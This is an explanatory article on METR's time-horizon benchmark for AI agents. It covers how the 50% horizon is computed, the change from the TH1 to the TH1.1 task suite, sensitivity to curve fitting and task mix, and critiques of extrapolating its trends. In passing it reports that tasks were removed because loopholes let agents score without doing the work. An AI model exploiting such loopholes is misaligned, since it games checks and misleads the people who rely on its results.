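# How well autonomous-task benchmarks measure the ability to do long tasks in general

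## What a time horizon is and which tasks it is measured on

A time horizon measures an autonomous AI agent's ability in units of human working time. An agent here is a language model connected to software that lets it run commands, edit files and work through many steps without a person's help. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, published its first time horizons in March 2025, and its chart of them has become one of the best-known charts of AI progress. On that chart, the leading model of early 2023 has a time horizon of about four minutes, and the leading model of spring 2026 has one of sixteen hours or more.

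These figures are based mostly on tasks from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, but many people take them as a general measure of how long a task an AI can do on its own.

### The definition

An agent's 50% time horizon on a given set of tasks is how long a human takes to do a task that the agent has a 50% chance of completing. For example, an agent with a one-hour horizon has a roughly even chance of completing a task that takes skilled programmers about an hour, such as writing a data-conversion script, with a higher chance on shorter tasks and a lower chance on longer ones.

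*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) is the METR paper that introduced the method. The researchers first timed skilled professionals, whom METR calls baseliners, as they attempted the tasks. Each task's human time was the geometric mean of the successful attempts, which one very slow attempt distorts less than it would an ordinary average. For 21 tasks, the researchers had to estimate the time. AI agents then attempted each task about eight times, and a program marked every run as a success or a failure. The researchers fitted a curve to the success rates, and the human time at which it passes 50% is the 50% time horizon. The same curve gives an 80% time horizon, which in their data was four to six times shorter.

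Kwa and colleagues measured tasks in human time so that they could compare models across years. Models improve so fast that they soon score near the maximum on each benchmark, and a score on an old benchmark cannot be compared with a score on a new one. Hours of human work put GPT-2, which dates from 2019, on the same scale as a model from 2025. Human time also tracks how difficult tasks are for models reasonably well. When Kwa and colleagues plotted average success rates against the logarithm of human time, a straight line accounted for about four fifths of the variation.

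METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page with the group's current estimates, explains that the hours in a time horizon refer to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent runs. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write in one go what a programmer would build up by trial and error. An agent with a two-hour horizon might finish a task that takes a person two hours in a fraction of that time. Running all night without producing anything useful would not change its horizon.

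An agent with a two-hour horizon can still fail consistently on some two-hour tasks, even within METR's own collection. METR gives the example of GPT-5, when its estimated horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on around a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The 50% success rate used to define the horizon therefore mainly reflects which tasks the agent can do, and only partly reflects chance variation between runs. The horizon doesn't show which of these three groups a particular two-hour task belongs to.

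METR also restricts what counts as a single task. It counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each do one. Its idea of a long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals a new fault that only someone who remembers the earlier repairs can understand.

### Three sources of tasks

METR's first suite, TH1, had 170 tasks from three sources.

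The shortest 66 tasks, called Software Atomic Actions (SWAA), are single steps that take a person between one and thirty seconds. In one, the test-taker picks which of four files, including "credentials.txt" and "main.py", is most likely to contain a password. Others involve choosing which team in a company should look into an alert, or filling in one missing word of code. METR wrote these tasks because its others were far too hard for early models (GPT-2 had a horizon of two seconds). To keep the choice of tasks fair, the writers worked without seeing how any model performed. They wrote 71, then dropped five that more than one human had failed.

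Most of the longer tasks come from HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks). TH1 used 97 HCAST tasks from 46 families, which are groups of similar tasks on which results tend to rise and fall together. The tasks take people between one minute and thirty hours and cover software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and some general reasoning. A typical 56-minute task gives the agent data files in one format and samples of the output, and the agent has to infer the conversion rules and write a script that applies them. One of the shortest tasks is to look up a simple fact on Wikipedia, while an eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run thirty times faster without breaking anything. An agent can solve all of the tasks by typing text at a command line, and few involve images. Each task comes with written instructions, any files the solver needs, and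 a scoring program.

RE-Bench supplies the last seven tasks, which are all research engineering in machine learning and rated at eight hours. In one, the agent must turn the small version of GPT-2 into an effective chatbot. Another language model compares the chatbot with two other versions of GPT-2, and the agent's score is the share of comparisons the chatbot wins. Human experts had eight hours to get the highest score they could on each task, and an agent succeeds if it matches the average score of those who worked for seven to nine hours. In HCAST, the human time is instead how long successful people took to reach a set target.

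This explains the mix of task lengths in TH1. Nearly 40% of its tasks take a person 30 seconds or less, and these are mainly useful for estimating the time horizons of models that nobody now considers advanced. Few of its tasks could help estimate the time horizon of a strong model.

### From 170 tasks to 228

In January 2026 METR replaced TH1 with a larger suite, TH1.1. It added 73 tasks, all from HCAST, and removed 15, for a total of 228. It also revised 53 of the tasks it kept, changing the task definition, the human time or both. The added tasks were not in the original paper and passed METR's quality checks later. The tasks it removed or revised generally had confusing descriptions, scoring errors, or loopholes that let an agent get the score without doing the task.

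The number of tasks rated at eight hours or more went from 14 to 31, about one in seven of the new suite. METR had human times measured under its standard conditions for only five of those 31, and used estimates for the other 26. A twelve-hour horizon on the chart therefore depends on a few dozen tasks, most of them with estimated times.

METR acknowledged that enlarging the task suite probably changed what the suite measures. It had no rigid rule for choosing tasks, and it thought the new ones likely had a slightly different spread of difficulty. METR had never sharply defined the task distribution, the wider population of tasks that a suite is supposed to represent, and it wrote that the update had made clear how important such a definition was.

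### The headline series

The table lists the main data points in the TH1.1 series. The first four rows are from METR's January 2026 announcement. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 are from Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. OpenAI makes the GPT models and Anthropic makes the Claude models.

| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version, March 2023) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
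| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | at least 16 hours | above the reliable range |

METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting in March 2026, so its current values for the models in the January rows may differ somewhat from those shown.

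The intervals widen as the horizons grow because, as Lee explains, METR needs both tasks that a model can do and harder ones that it cannot to estimate its horizon. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, which left few tasks to set an upper bound. David Rein of METR said, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it attached a notice to the whole chart that read, "Measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite." The last row is therefore a lower bound, which shows that Mythos's horizon is beyond the suite's reliable range but gives little indication of how far beyond.

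The measured growth rate of time horizons depends on the starting year. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time (the time it takes the best measured horizon to double) of 207 days for 2019 to early 2025. In January 2026, METR estimated 196 days for the full series, 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. Part of that speedup came from METR's enlarged task suite. On the old suite, the doubling time was 165 days for models since 2023 and 109 days for models since 2024. The enlarged suite lowered the horizon estimates for early versions of GPT-4 and raised the one for GPT-5 by 55%, and both changes make the trend steeper.

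The doubling time is still more reliable than any single horizon. If METR happens to pick tasks that are easy for machines, every model's horizon comes out too high together, so the doubling time is less affected. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous outside re-analysis, also suggests this. When it allowed for uncertainty in the human times, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

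A steady doubling in hours need not mean steady progress in ability, though. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statistician William Fithian (2026) re-analysed results from 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks. He dropped METR's assumption that each doubling of the time a task takes a human makes it harder for an AI by the same amount. Difficulty for the AI systems hardly rose between tasks that take humans about two minutes and tasks that take thirty. Raising the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains and look the same on the chart.

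In early September 2026, Claude Mythos Preview was still the latest entry in METR's log of updates, and METR had not published a horizon for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's report of 20 November, contains the newer measurements. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update (TH2) adds far longer and more open-ended tasks.

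### What the number is supposed to tell us

External validity is whether a result found on the suite also holds for tasks outside it. It matters a lot because people use the horizon to make forecasts. Kwa and colleagues extended their trend to a horizon of one working month, 167 hours, and their central estimate for reaching it on software tasks was mid-2029. Faster trends give much earlier dates. Starting from 16 hours, a horizon that doubles every 131 days reaches 167 hours in about 15 months, and one that doubles every 89 days does so in about 10. But the longest task in TH1 takes a person 30 hours, so nobody has observed an agent on a task in that suite that is close to a month long. Kwa and colleagues attributed most of their uncertainty to external validity and to possible changes in the trend, neither of which their error bars include.

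METR says a two-hour horizon does not mean that an AI can do all the intellectual tasks a person new to the work could do in two hours, because its task distribution is "primarily composed of software engineering, machine learning, or cybersecurity tasks." It expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work, so a model with a horizon of hours in one kind of work might have a horizon of minutes or less in another. METR also says that an eight-hour horizon would not let AI automate all jobs, partly because the tasks come from so few fields. In addition, its human times are those of someone without background in the project, such as a new hire, and most jobs involve working with other people and pursuing goals that no program can score.

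Gary Marcus makes the same point in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, written after the Mythos result. He objects that the chart covers only software development and that a 50% success rate is a low bar for anyone who needs reliable work. As an example of a task the chart doesn't cover, he gives watching a new two-hour film and discussing the plot sensibly. He reports no test of whether Mythos could do that, so the example shows only that the chart doesn't measure this ability, which METR would probably accept.

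People still disagree about claims weaker than "an agent with a two-hour time horizon can do all two-hour tasks". The weakest is that the agent would do equally well on new tasks of the same kind, meaning self-contained tasks in software or a neighbouring field, with a program to check the answer. A stronger claim is that other kinds of work have lower horizons that double at a similar pace. If so, the chart would be a poor guide to what AI can do in, say, legal work today, but quite a good guide to how soon that will change. The strongest of the three is that the hours themselves carry over to ordinary jobs, which is how headlines tend to use them. Evidence for the first claim does little to support the third, because a suite of tidy software tasks could be an excellent guide to similar tasks and still mislead badly about a month spent running a project.

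## How the mix of tasks changes the estimate

A time horizon summarizes about a thousand passes and failures as one number of hours. That number depends on the agent's ability, the curve METR fits to the results, and the tasks in the benchmark. METR's checks suggest that the choice of tasks matters more than the choice of curve.

### From passes and failures to hours

METR now runs each agent six times on each task, down from about eight in its first paper. The agent's success rate on a task is the share of runs that pass. In their statistical re-analysis, Drew Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of cases an agent either passed or failed every run of a task. If the runs were independent, the fitted curves would predict about 60%. Repeating the same tasks therefore adds little information, and it is mainly adding tasks to the suite that makes a horizon more precise.

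METR then assumes that an agent's chance of success falls along an S-shaped curve, called a logistic curve, as tasks get longer:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

- p is the predicted probability that the agent completes the task.
- t is the task's human time.
- h is the agent's 50% time horizon.
- β is the slope, which sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer.
- e is the constant 2.718, and ln is the natural logarithm.

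When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half, which is why h is the 50% horizon. Because the formula uses logarithms, each doubling of human time changes the exponent by the same amount, whether from one minute to two or from eight hours to sixteen.

The fitted numbers h and β also determine the 80% time horizon, which is h divided by 4^(1/β). When β is 0.86, the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon. Thomas Kwa of METR points out that the top and bottom of the curve cannot move separately because the fit has only these two numbers to adjust, so an agent that gets better at tasks it usually fails can end up with a lower 80% horizon.

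METR chooses the h and β that make the observed results most likely. For each task, it computes S ln p + (1 − S) ln(1 − p), where S is the observed success rate and p is the probability of success the curve predicts, and multiplies this by a weight. The chosen h and β maximize the sum over all tasks. This sum drops sharply when the curve predicts almost certain success and the agent fails, so a few failures on very easy tasks can change the whole curve.

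The weights keep large task families from dominating the estimate. Each task in a family of n tasks has a weight of 1/√n, so a family of 16 similar tasks counts as much as four tasks with no similar tasks in the set. This is a compromise between counting every task equally and counting every family equally. Removing the weights changed the time horizons by less than 10% in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), a research note by Alexander Barry.

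METR calculates the confidence interval by bootstrapping. It draws task families at random from the suite, allowing repeats, then draws tasks within those families and runs within those tasks. It fits the curve again to this resampled data and records the horizon. Kwa and colleagues did this 10,000 times and took the middle 95% of the results as the interval. The interval therefore shows how much the horizon might have varied if METR had picked other families of the same general kind, but not how much it might have changed if the suite had included other kinds of task.

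METR calculates each agent's interval separately, which makes comparisons between agents look less certain than they are. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a LessWrong post, objects that the intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet is obviously more capable. But both models attempted the same tasks, and models tend to do unexpectedly well or badly on the same ones. Kwa and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.38 between models in how far their success on a task differed from what its length would predict. A lucky draw of easy tasks would therefore raise both horizons and leave much of the gap between them. The objection is stronger for small differences, and Kwa himself sees little point in asking whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

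### One agent, two mixes

Nguyen and Fithian explicitly define an agent's horizon in terms of a task distribution, so it is undefined without one. For each human time, they average the agent's chance of success over all the tasks in the distribution that take a person that long. The 50% horizon is the human time at which this average crosses one half.

Suppose, for example, that an agent has a horizon of 4 hours on cybersecurity tasks and 1 hour on everything else. Its chance of success on each kind of task follows a logistic curve with a slope of one, 1/(1 + 2.718^−(log2 h − log2 t)), where h is its horizon on that kind of task and t is the task's length. Its success rate on a mixed suite is the average of the two curves, weighted by each kind's share of the tasks.

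If 80% of the tasks are cybersecurity tasks, the agent's average success rate falls to 50% at a task length of about 3.2 hours, which is its horizon. At that length, it completes 58.5% of the cybersecurity tasks and 16% of the others. If only 20% are cybersecurity tasks, its horizon is about 1.3 hours.

Now suppose that the agent's cybersecurity horizon rises from 4 to 16 hours and nothing else about it changes.

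| Share of cybersecurity tasks | Overall horizon before | Overall horizon after | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3.2 hours | 11.5 hours | 3.6-fold |
| 20% | 1.3 hours | 1.4 hours | 1.1-fold |

In the second mix, the improvement barely raises the overall horizon because the agent still fails most of the other tasks that take much more than an hour. Even an agent that never failed a cybersecurity task would have an overall horizon of only 1.4 hours.

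The mix of tasks also affects doubling times, which limits how far they can be trusted. If the improvement in the example took a year, the overall horizon would double about every six and a half months in the first mix and about every seven years in the second. If a suite is too easy and inflates every model's horizon by the same factor, the doubling time stays the same. But too many tasks from a field where AI is improving unusually fast will distort it, and testing more models on the same suite won't reveal the error.

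In a real suite, the mix also varies with task length. METR notes that its tasks differ in topic and in how tidy they are, so the kinds that are common at a given length strongly influence the estimate. When METR first published a horizon for Claude Opus 4.5, a commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins* pointed out that the model had passed about a quarter of the tasks that take people two to four hours, but about half of those that take four to sixteen. Longer work is unlikely to be easier for the model in general, so the longer tasks in the suite were probably of kinds that suited it, and these helped to set its horizon.

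These problems matter because METR did not draw its tasks at random from a well-defined population, such as all the work that software engineers do. Kwa says that METR, like most benchmark makers, mostly writes tasks that current models cannot do but that models might manage in a year or two. METR tries to make the tasks equally fair to people and machines, but Kwa accepts that choosing them this way could bias the result.

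*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) reached the same view after applying METR's method to Project Euler, a public collection of mathematical problems that people solve by writing programs. The paper found the method robust and easy to read, but it treats the resulting horizons as benchmark-specific summaries that depend on the task family, the human baseline and the mix of attempts available for each model.

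### What happened between TH1 and TH1.1

METR changed its task suite in January 2026 and measured several models on both versions. This comparison comes closest to testing how much the choice of tasks changes the estimate. The table shows both horizons for the seven models for which METR published them.

| Model | TH1 | TH1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | −35% |
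| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 minutes | 101 minutes | +18% |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

The changes to individual models' horizons look moderate, but they go in opposite directions for old and new models. GPT-5's horizon was about 26 times that of the first GPT-4 on TH1 and about 61 times on TH1.1. The enlarged suite therefore added more than one doubling over the same period, which shortened the doubling time since 2023. The doubling time for the full series did not change, but METR had kept the TH1 horizons of the three oldest models, so the early part of the trend had little room to change.

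METR also changed the software that runs the agents, from its own system, Vivaria, to Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute develops. To separate the two effects, METR ran five models on the old tasks in both systems. Their horizons did not change in a consistent direction. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 minutes in Vivaria to 164 in Inspect, while o3's fell from 94 to 78. METR also ran three models on the new suite in both systems, and each model's horizon was almost the same in both. METR concluded that most of the shift came from the tasks and from random variation between runs. For o3, the new tasks may have had a larger effect than the table suggests, because its horizon in Inspect was 78 minutes on the old suite and about two hours on the new one.

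The new horizons generally fall within the old confidence intervals, but this is only limited reassurance. Those intervals allow for a completely new set of tasks, as METR acknowledges when it compares the doubling times, whereas TH1.1 kept 155 of the 170 old tasks, 102 of them unchanged. A suite with no tasks in common with TH1 could easily have moved the horizons further.

The larger suite made the measurements more precise for the most capable models. On TH1, the upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times the estimate, and on TH1.1 it was 2.3 times. METR had said in its original announcement that the high upper end reflected a shortage of long tasks more than anything about the model. Within weeks, the larger suite also had too few long tasks to measure a stronger model precisely.

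### Claude Opus 4.6 at the edge of the suite

METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 has a very wide interval, and Joel Becker of METR told Lee how little it would take to change such a figure. Adding or removing a single task, he said, could move an estimate of about 14.5 hours to something like 8 or 20. (His 14.5 hours seems to be the figure from before METR's correction in March 2026.)

The correction shows how much the curve can matter when a model is this close to the limit of the suite. METR's calculation had previously included a penalty on steep slopes, which made every curve slightly too shallow. This tended to lower the 50% horizon for weak models and raised it for strong ones, so progress looked a little faster than it was. Removing the penalty reduced the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, according to METR's note on modelling assumptions.

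Barry also looked for other choices that might matter as much. In one test, he took Claude Opus 4.6's results and changed every failure on tasks under 15 minutes to a success. Although the changed results are better, the estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours.

The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but real models occasionally fail them. Those failures make the whole fitted curve shallower. The suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours, where failures would pull the curve down, so the shallower curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. Part of the model's 12-hour horizon therefore comes from mistakes on tasks that take a person a few minutes.

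METR also tried eleven other ways of drawing the curve. One caps the chance of success at 99.5% even for the easiest tasks, and another averages the success rate over tasks of similar length. For Claude Opus 4.6, the reasonable methods give estimates that differ by a factor of about 1.5 for the 50% horizon and 2 for the 80% horizon. For recent models, the alternatives lower the 50% horizon by up to 35%. To see which curve predicts best, Barry left out one task family at a time and predicted each model's results on it. A logistic curve with the same slope for all models did best, which suggests that the suite has too few tasks to estimate a separate slope for each model.

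Changing the tasks had a bigger effect. About 15% of TH1.1 is public, including all five of its remaining RE-Bench tasks, which are eight-hour machine learning research problems. Leaving out the public tasks changes most models' 50% horizons by 5 to 10%, but it cuts Claude Opus 4.6's by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

Almost all of that difference comes from RE-Bench. On four of its tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had passed between 0% and 50% of its runs, while Claude Opus 4.6 passed between 86% and 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the newer model on any of the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. Barry attributes the improvement to Claude Opus 4.6 being particularly good at optimising a measurable quantity, such as a program's running time, which these tasks require. If he is right, the scores are genuine,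 but nearly five hours of the horizon still depend on a handful of tasks of one type.

Barry considers the task distribution the most important source of uncertainty in the results, ahead of the choice of curve. He estimates that this uncertainty is often a factor of two in either direction. Most of the alternative analyses stayed within the existing intervals, but they mostly lowered the horizons of recent models, and correcting errors in the human times would lower them too. The current estimates for the strongest models are therefore more likely to be too high than too low, at least as measurements of this suite. The task distribution also affects how much the curve matters. The choice of curve matters so much for Claude Opus 4.6 because few of METR's tasks are long enough to show where its success rate falls off.

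### Where human time stops predicting difficulty

In place of METR's assumption that every doubling of human time adds the same difficulty, Nguyen and Fithian let the data determine the relationship. To follow what they did, it helps to rewrite METR's formula as

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log2 t

where α stands for the agent's ability and β log2 t for the difficulty of the task. The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of success. It is zero when success and failure are equally likely. As their point of comparison, Nguyen and Fithian used the version with one slope for all models, which had done best in Barry's tests.

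Nguyen and Fithian's first model replaces log2 t with a flexible function f(log2 t). The function is a monotone spline, a smooth curve made of joined pieces that can rise at varying rates or stay level, but never fall. Under this model, longer tasks are therefore at least as hard for AI as shorter ones. METR had earlier tried fitting splines without improving its predictions, probably because it fitted a separate one to each AI system. Nguyen and Fithian fitted one curve to the results of all 26 systems together, which gave them far more data for estimating its shape.

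The second model uses item-response theory, a set of methods that test designers use to estimate the ability of students and the difficulty of questions at the same time. METR's approach borrows from this theory but takes each task's difficulty directly from its human time. In Nguyen and Fithian's second model, every task has its own difficulty, θ, which takes the place of log2 t in the formula. They estimate θ from the pattern of which AI systems pass the task and which fail it. It has three parts:

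θ = f(log2 t) + family effect + task effect

Nguyen and Fithian's model divides a task's difficulty into three parts. The first is the difficulty expected from the time humans take, the second is shared by all tasks in a family, and the third is specific to the task. The model also accounts for the strong agreement between repeated runs, so eight identical results do not count as eight independent pieces of evidence. To calculate a horizon, Nguyen and Fithian average over the spread of difficulties they would expect in a new task from a new family.

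They then compared the models on tasks not used to fit them. They divided the 79 task families into five groups, fitted each model to four groups and scored its predictions on the fifth, using twelve measures of accuracy. Both new models had better average scores than METR's straight-line approach on all twelve. The improvement was mostly for AI systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, most of them from the GPT-4 generation. Some of these systems' new horizons fall outside METR's original 95% intervals. For most individual systems the difference was inconclusive, and for the strongest ones the three approaches gave almost the same curve. The new models are therefore better evidence about the shape of the middle of METR's chart than about its latest points.

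That middle contains the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes, with difficulty climbing steadily on either side of it.

Nguyen and Fithian first consider what this means for predictiveness, which is how well the time a task takes a person predicts whether an AI will succeed at it. Predictiveness is strong over METR's whole suite but weak among tasks that take between 2 and 30 minutes. If one task takes a person 5 minutes and another takes 25, you can infer little from that about which one an AI is more likely to complete. METR has also found predictiveness weak in some other kinds of work, such as answering questions about videos.

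The second is comparability, which is whether equal steps in the horizon represent equal gains in ability. They don't if difficulty rises steeply with task length over some ranges and barely rises over others. Suppose that 3-minute and 30-minute tasks are about equally hard for AI. An agent slightly below that level of ability fails most tasks of both lengths, and an agent slightly above it passes most of them. A small improvement can then move the horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time, from about 3 minutes to about 30. Where difficulty rises with the time tasks take humans, a tenfold increase in the horizon requires a much larger gain in ability.

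Even so, METR's chart does not necessarily exaggerate the progress of the GPT-4 generation. Nguyen and Fithian also plotted each system's ability, α, without converting it to hours. After they rescaled it to fit METR's axis, the result was almost identical to METR's chart, and closer to it than the horizons from their second model. METR's straight line seems to leave out the flat stretch and therefore track ability quite well. The steps on its chart are thus reasonable measures of progress on this suite, but the hours are less reliable for models in the flat stretch. Nguyen and Fithian say that if the true relationship is not straight, such an estimate should not be called a time horizon at all.

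*BRIDGE* (2026) also used item-response theory to estimate the difficulty of METR's tasks, and found that a straight line through the logarithm of human time accounts for 81% of the variation. This doesn't rule out the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian describe, because a line can fit that well over a range from seconds to 30 hours and still miss a level section in the middle. *BRIDGE* then estimates human times for tasks in other benchmarks from how difficult they are for AI models. If Nguyen and Fithian are right, a task whose difficulty matches the flat stretch could take a person anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes.

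The flat stretch may have more to do with METR's tasks than with AI in general. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of their human baseliners and found that, on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Some of the differences in human time at these lengths may therefore reflect overhead that barely affects an AI. Near the flat stretch, at about one minute, the source of the tasks also changes from METR's single-step questions to HCAST, and Kwa and colleagues noticed a jump in success rates between the two. A different suite might have a flat stretch at another length, or none at all.

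For the same reason, the shape of the curve at the lengths METR has tested gives little indication of its shape at longer ones. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why tasks longer than 30 hours should continue the roughly straight line that runs from half an hour upwards. If difficulty levels off again, for example because week-long tasks mostly repeat the kinds of steps in day-long ones, a small gain in ability could take the horizon from a day to a week. If difficulty rises more steeply, perhaps because longer projects depend on remembering earlier decisions, horizons could stall while models kept improving. A straight-line fit would not reveal either change, so Nguyen and Fithian suggest plotting each task's estimated difficulty against its human time whenever a suite gains longer tasks. They also suggest charting the success rate at fixed lengths, such as one, four and sixteen hours, next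 to the horizon.

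## Cybersecurity and competition tasks in the range that sets the number

An agent's time horizon depends most on its results on tasks about as long as the horizon itself. For the best models of 2025, these were tasks that take people between one and four hours. METR's first suite had 14 of them, and critics object that too many were cybersecurity and machine-learning exercises of the kind AI companies were training their models to do.

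### Why tasks near the 50% point count most

When METR fits its curve, each task affects the result in proportion to the gap between the agent's score on it and the curve's prediction. The average slope in METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) implies that each doubling of task length multiplied the odds of failure by about 1.8 on METR's original suite. For an agent with a one-hour horizon, the curve then predicts 97% success on one-minute tasks, so passing one barely changes the estimated horizon. It predicts 50% on one-hour tasks, so either outcome has a much larger effect, with a pass raising the estimate and a failure lowering it. An unexpected failure on a very easy task also has a large effect, as it did for Claude Opus 4.6, but such failures are rare.

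The size of the effect depends on how many tasks are near the horizon. Suppose a suite has seven tasks for each doubling of length, as TH1 did between one and four hours. If the slope stays fixed and every task has the same weight, passing one more task raises the horizon by about a seventh of a doubling, or 10%, and passing two more raises it by 22%. The horizon can shift more if a model passes or fails a group of similar tasks together. If six such tasks changed from failure to success, the horizon would rise by about 80%.

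### Fourteen tasks

*How to game the METR plot*, a LessWrong post published in December 2025 just after METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, praises the idea of a time horizon but argues that people were inferring far too much from the chart, including about investment and when human-level AI would arrive. During 2025, the best models' horizons rose through the range from one to four hours, where METR's data came from only 14 tasks.

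The author then looked up the topics of these tasks in the HCAST paper, which briefly describes every task and orders them by how long they take humans. Between an hour and a half and three and a half hours, the author found mostly machine-learning engineering and capture-the-flag tasks, cybersecurity exercises where the solver must find a hidden string. A company that knows the topics can write similar training tasks or buy them from a supplier. OpenAI had openly targeted these skills in its Codex coding models.

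According to the post, companies probably train on such tasks for reasons other than cheating, but the effect on the chart is the same. A horizon measured on the skills companies are working hardest to improve is a poor guide to the skills they are neglecting.

This argument combines three claims that need different evidence. The mix of tasks might distort the length of the horizon in hours. It might also distort how fast the horizon grows. And training on similar tasks might raise scores without making models better at much else.

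### What the public figures show about fields

METR's paper and its announcement of TH1.1 count tasks by source and by length, but not by field. Kwa and colleagues sorted every task family by the expertise it requires, to see where newer models had improved, but the paper doesn't give the totals. The public run data, as Nguyen and Fithian describe them, record each task's source, family and human time, so anyone counting cybersecurity tasks must first classify the families. HCAST's descriptions don't provide the count either, because TH1 used only some of the HCAST tasks and the post's author couldn't tell which of the described tasks were the 14.

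These figures are therefore not enough to make a full table of fields by length. The table below gives the number of tasks at each length and what is known about their fields.

| Suite | Human time | Tasks | Fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| TH1 | 30 seconds or less | 66 | Single steps in software work |
| TH1 | 1 to 2 hours | 8 | Many capture-the-flag or machine-learning tasks, according to *How to game the METR plot* |
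| TH1 | 2 to 4 hours | 6 | Mostly capture-the-flag tasks, according to *How to game the METR plot* |
| TH1 | 8 hours or more | 14 | 7 machine-learning research tasks from RE-Bench; no count by field for the rest |
| TH1 | All other lengths | 76 | No count by field |
| TH1.1 | 30 seconds or less | 66 | Single steps in software work |
| TH1.1 | 1 minute to just under 8 hours | 131 | No count by field |
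| TH1.1 | 8 hours or more | 31 | 5 machine-learning research tasks from RE-Bench; no count by field for the rest |

TH1.1 has more tasks than TH1 in the range that sets the number, but they still come mostly from HCAST. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) counts 157 HCAST tasks in TH1.1, which is 97% of its tasks of a minute or more, up from 93% in TH1. The larger sample reduces the influence of any single task but does much less to reduce any bias in HCAST itself.

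The missing labels also limit other work on METR's data. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) re-analyses the individual runs from both suites to study how an agent's risk of failure changes as it works through a task. Its conclusions assume that the spread of difficulty is the same at every task length. That assumption can fail if the kinds of task change with length, and the error could go in either direction. The suggested remedy is to analyse each kind of task separately, but someone must first label the tasks by kind.

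### What competition-style tasks have in common

In a capture-the-flag task, someone has hidden an answer for the solver to find. The solver knows that the answer exists and what form it takes, and learns at once whether an attempt is right. Programming and mathematics contests are similar, and so are many machine-learning exercises. *BRIDGE* describes MLE-bench, a public collection of these exercises, as covering data preparation and model training and tuning. The solver gets the data and the measure of success along with the task. RE-Bench's research tasks have no single right answer, but they have a definite score, such as a program's running time.

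All this suits an AI agent. It can try many approaches quickly, drop the ones that fail and stop when the check succeeds. A person may also spend most of a contest looking for one idea, which a model trained on many earlier contests might recognise immediately. The task's human time would then reflect a long search that the model can skip. (Using contest solve times as human times causes further problems.)

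Someone running a month-long project usually has none of these advantages. They have to decide what is worth doing, judge whether half-finished work is good enough, and remember why they made earlier choices. There may be no answer to find, and they may not learn for weeks that an early decision was wrong. Kwa and colleagues list related gaps in their suite. None of the tasks requires dealing with other autonomous agents, very few penalize a single mistake, and the environment usually stays the same unless the agent changes it. Ordinary software tasks have these gaps too, so removing the contests wouldn't close them.

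Two tasks in the suite suggest that models do better when they can check their work quickly. Both required models to work out a hidden mathematical function while testing it as little as possible, and the models often couldn't tell whether their answer was right. These tasks were among the hardest for models compared with others of similar length. However, two tasks are limited evidence, and they may have been hard for other reasons.

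HCAST includes more than contests, however. METR designed most of its tasks to need economically useful skills. One task, for example, is to repair the input files for a molecular simulation. The post objects mainly to the mix of tasks that happened to fall between one and four hours.

### The effect on the level

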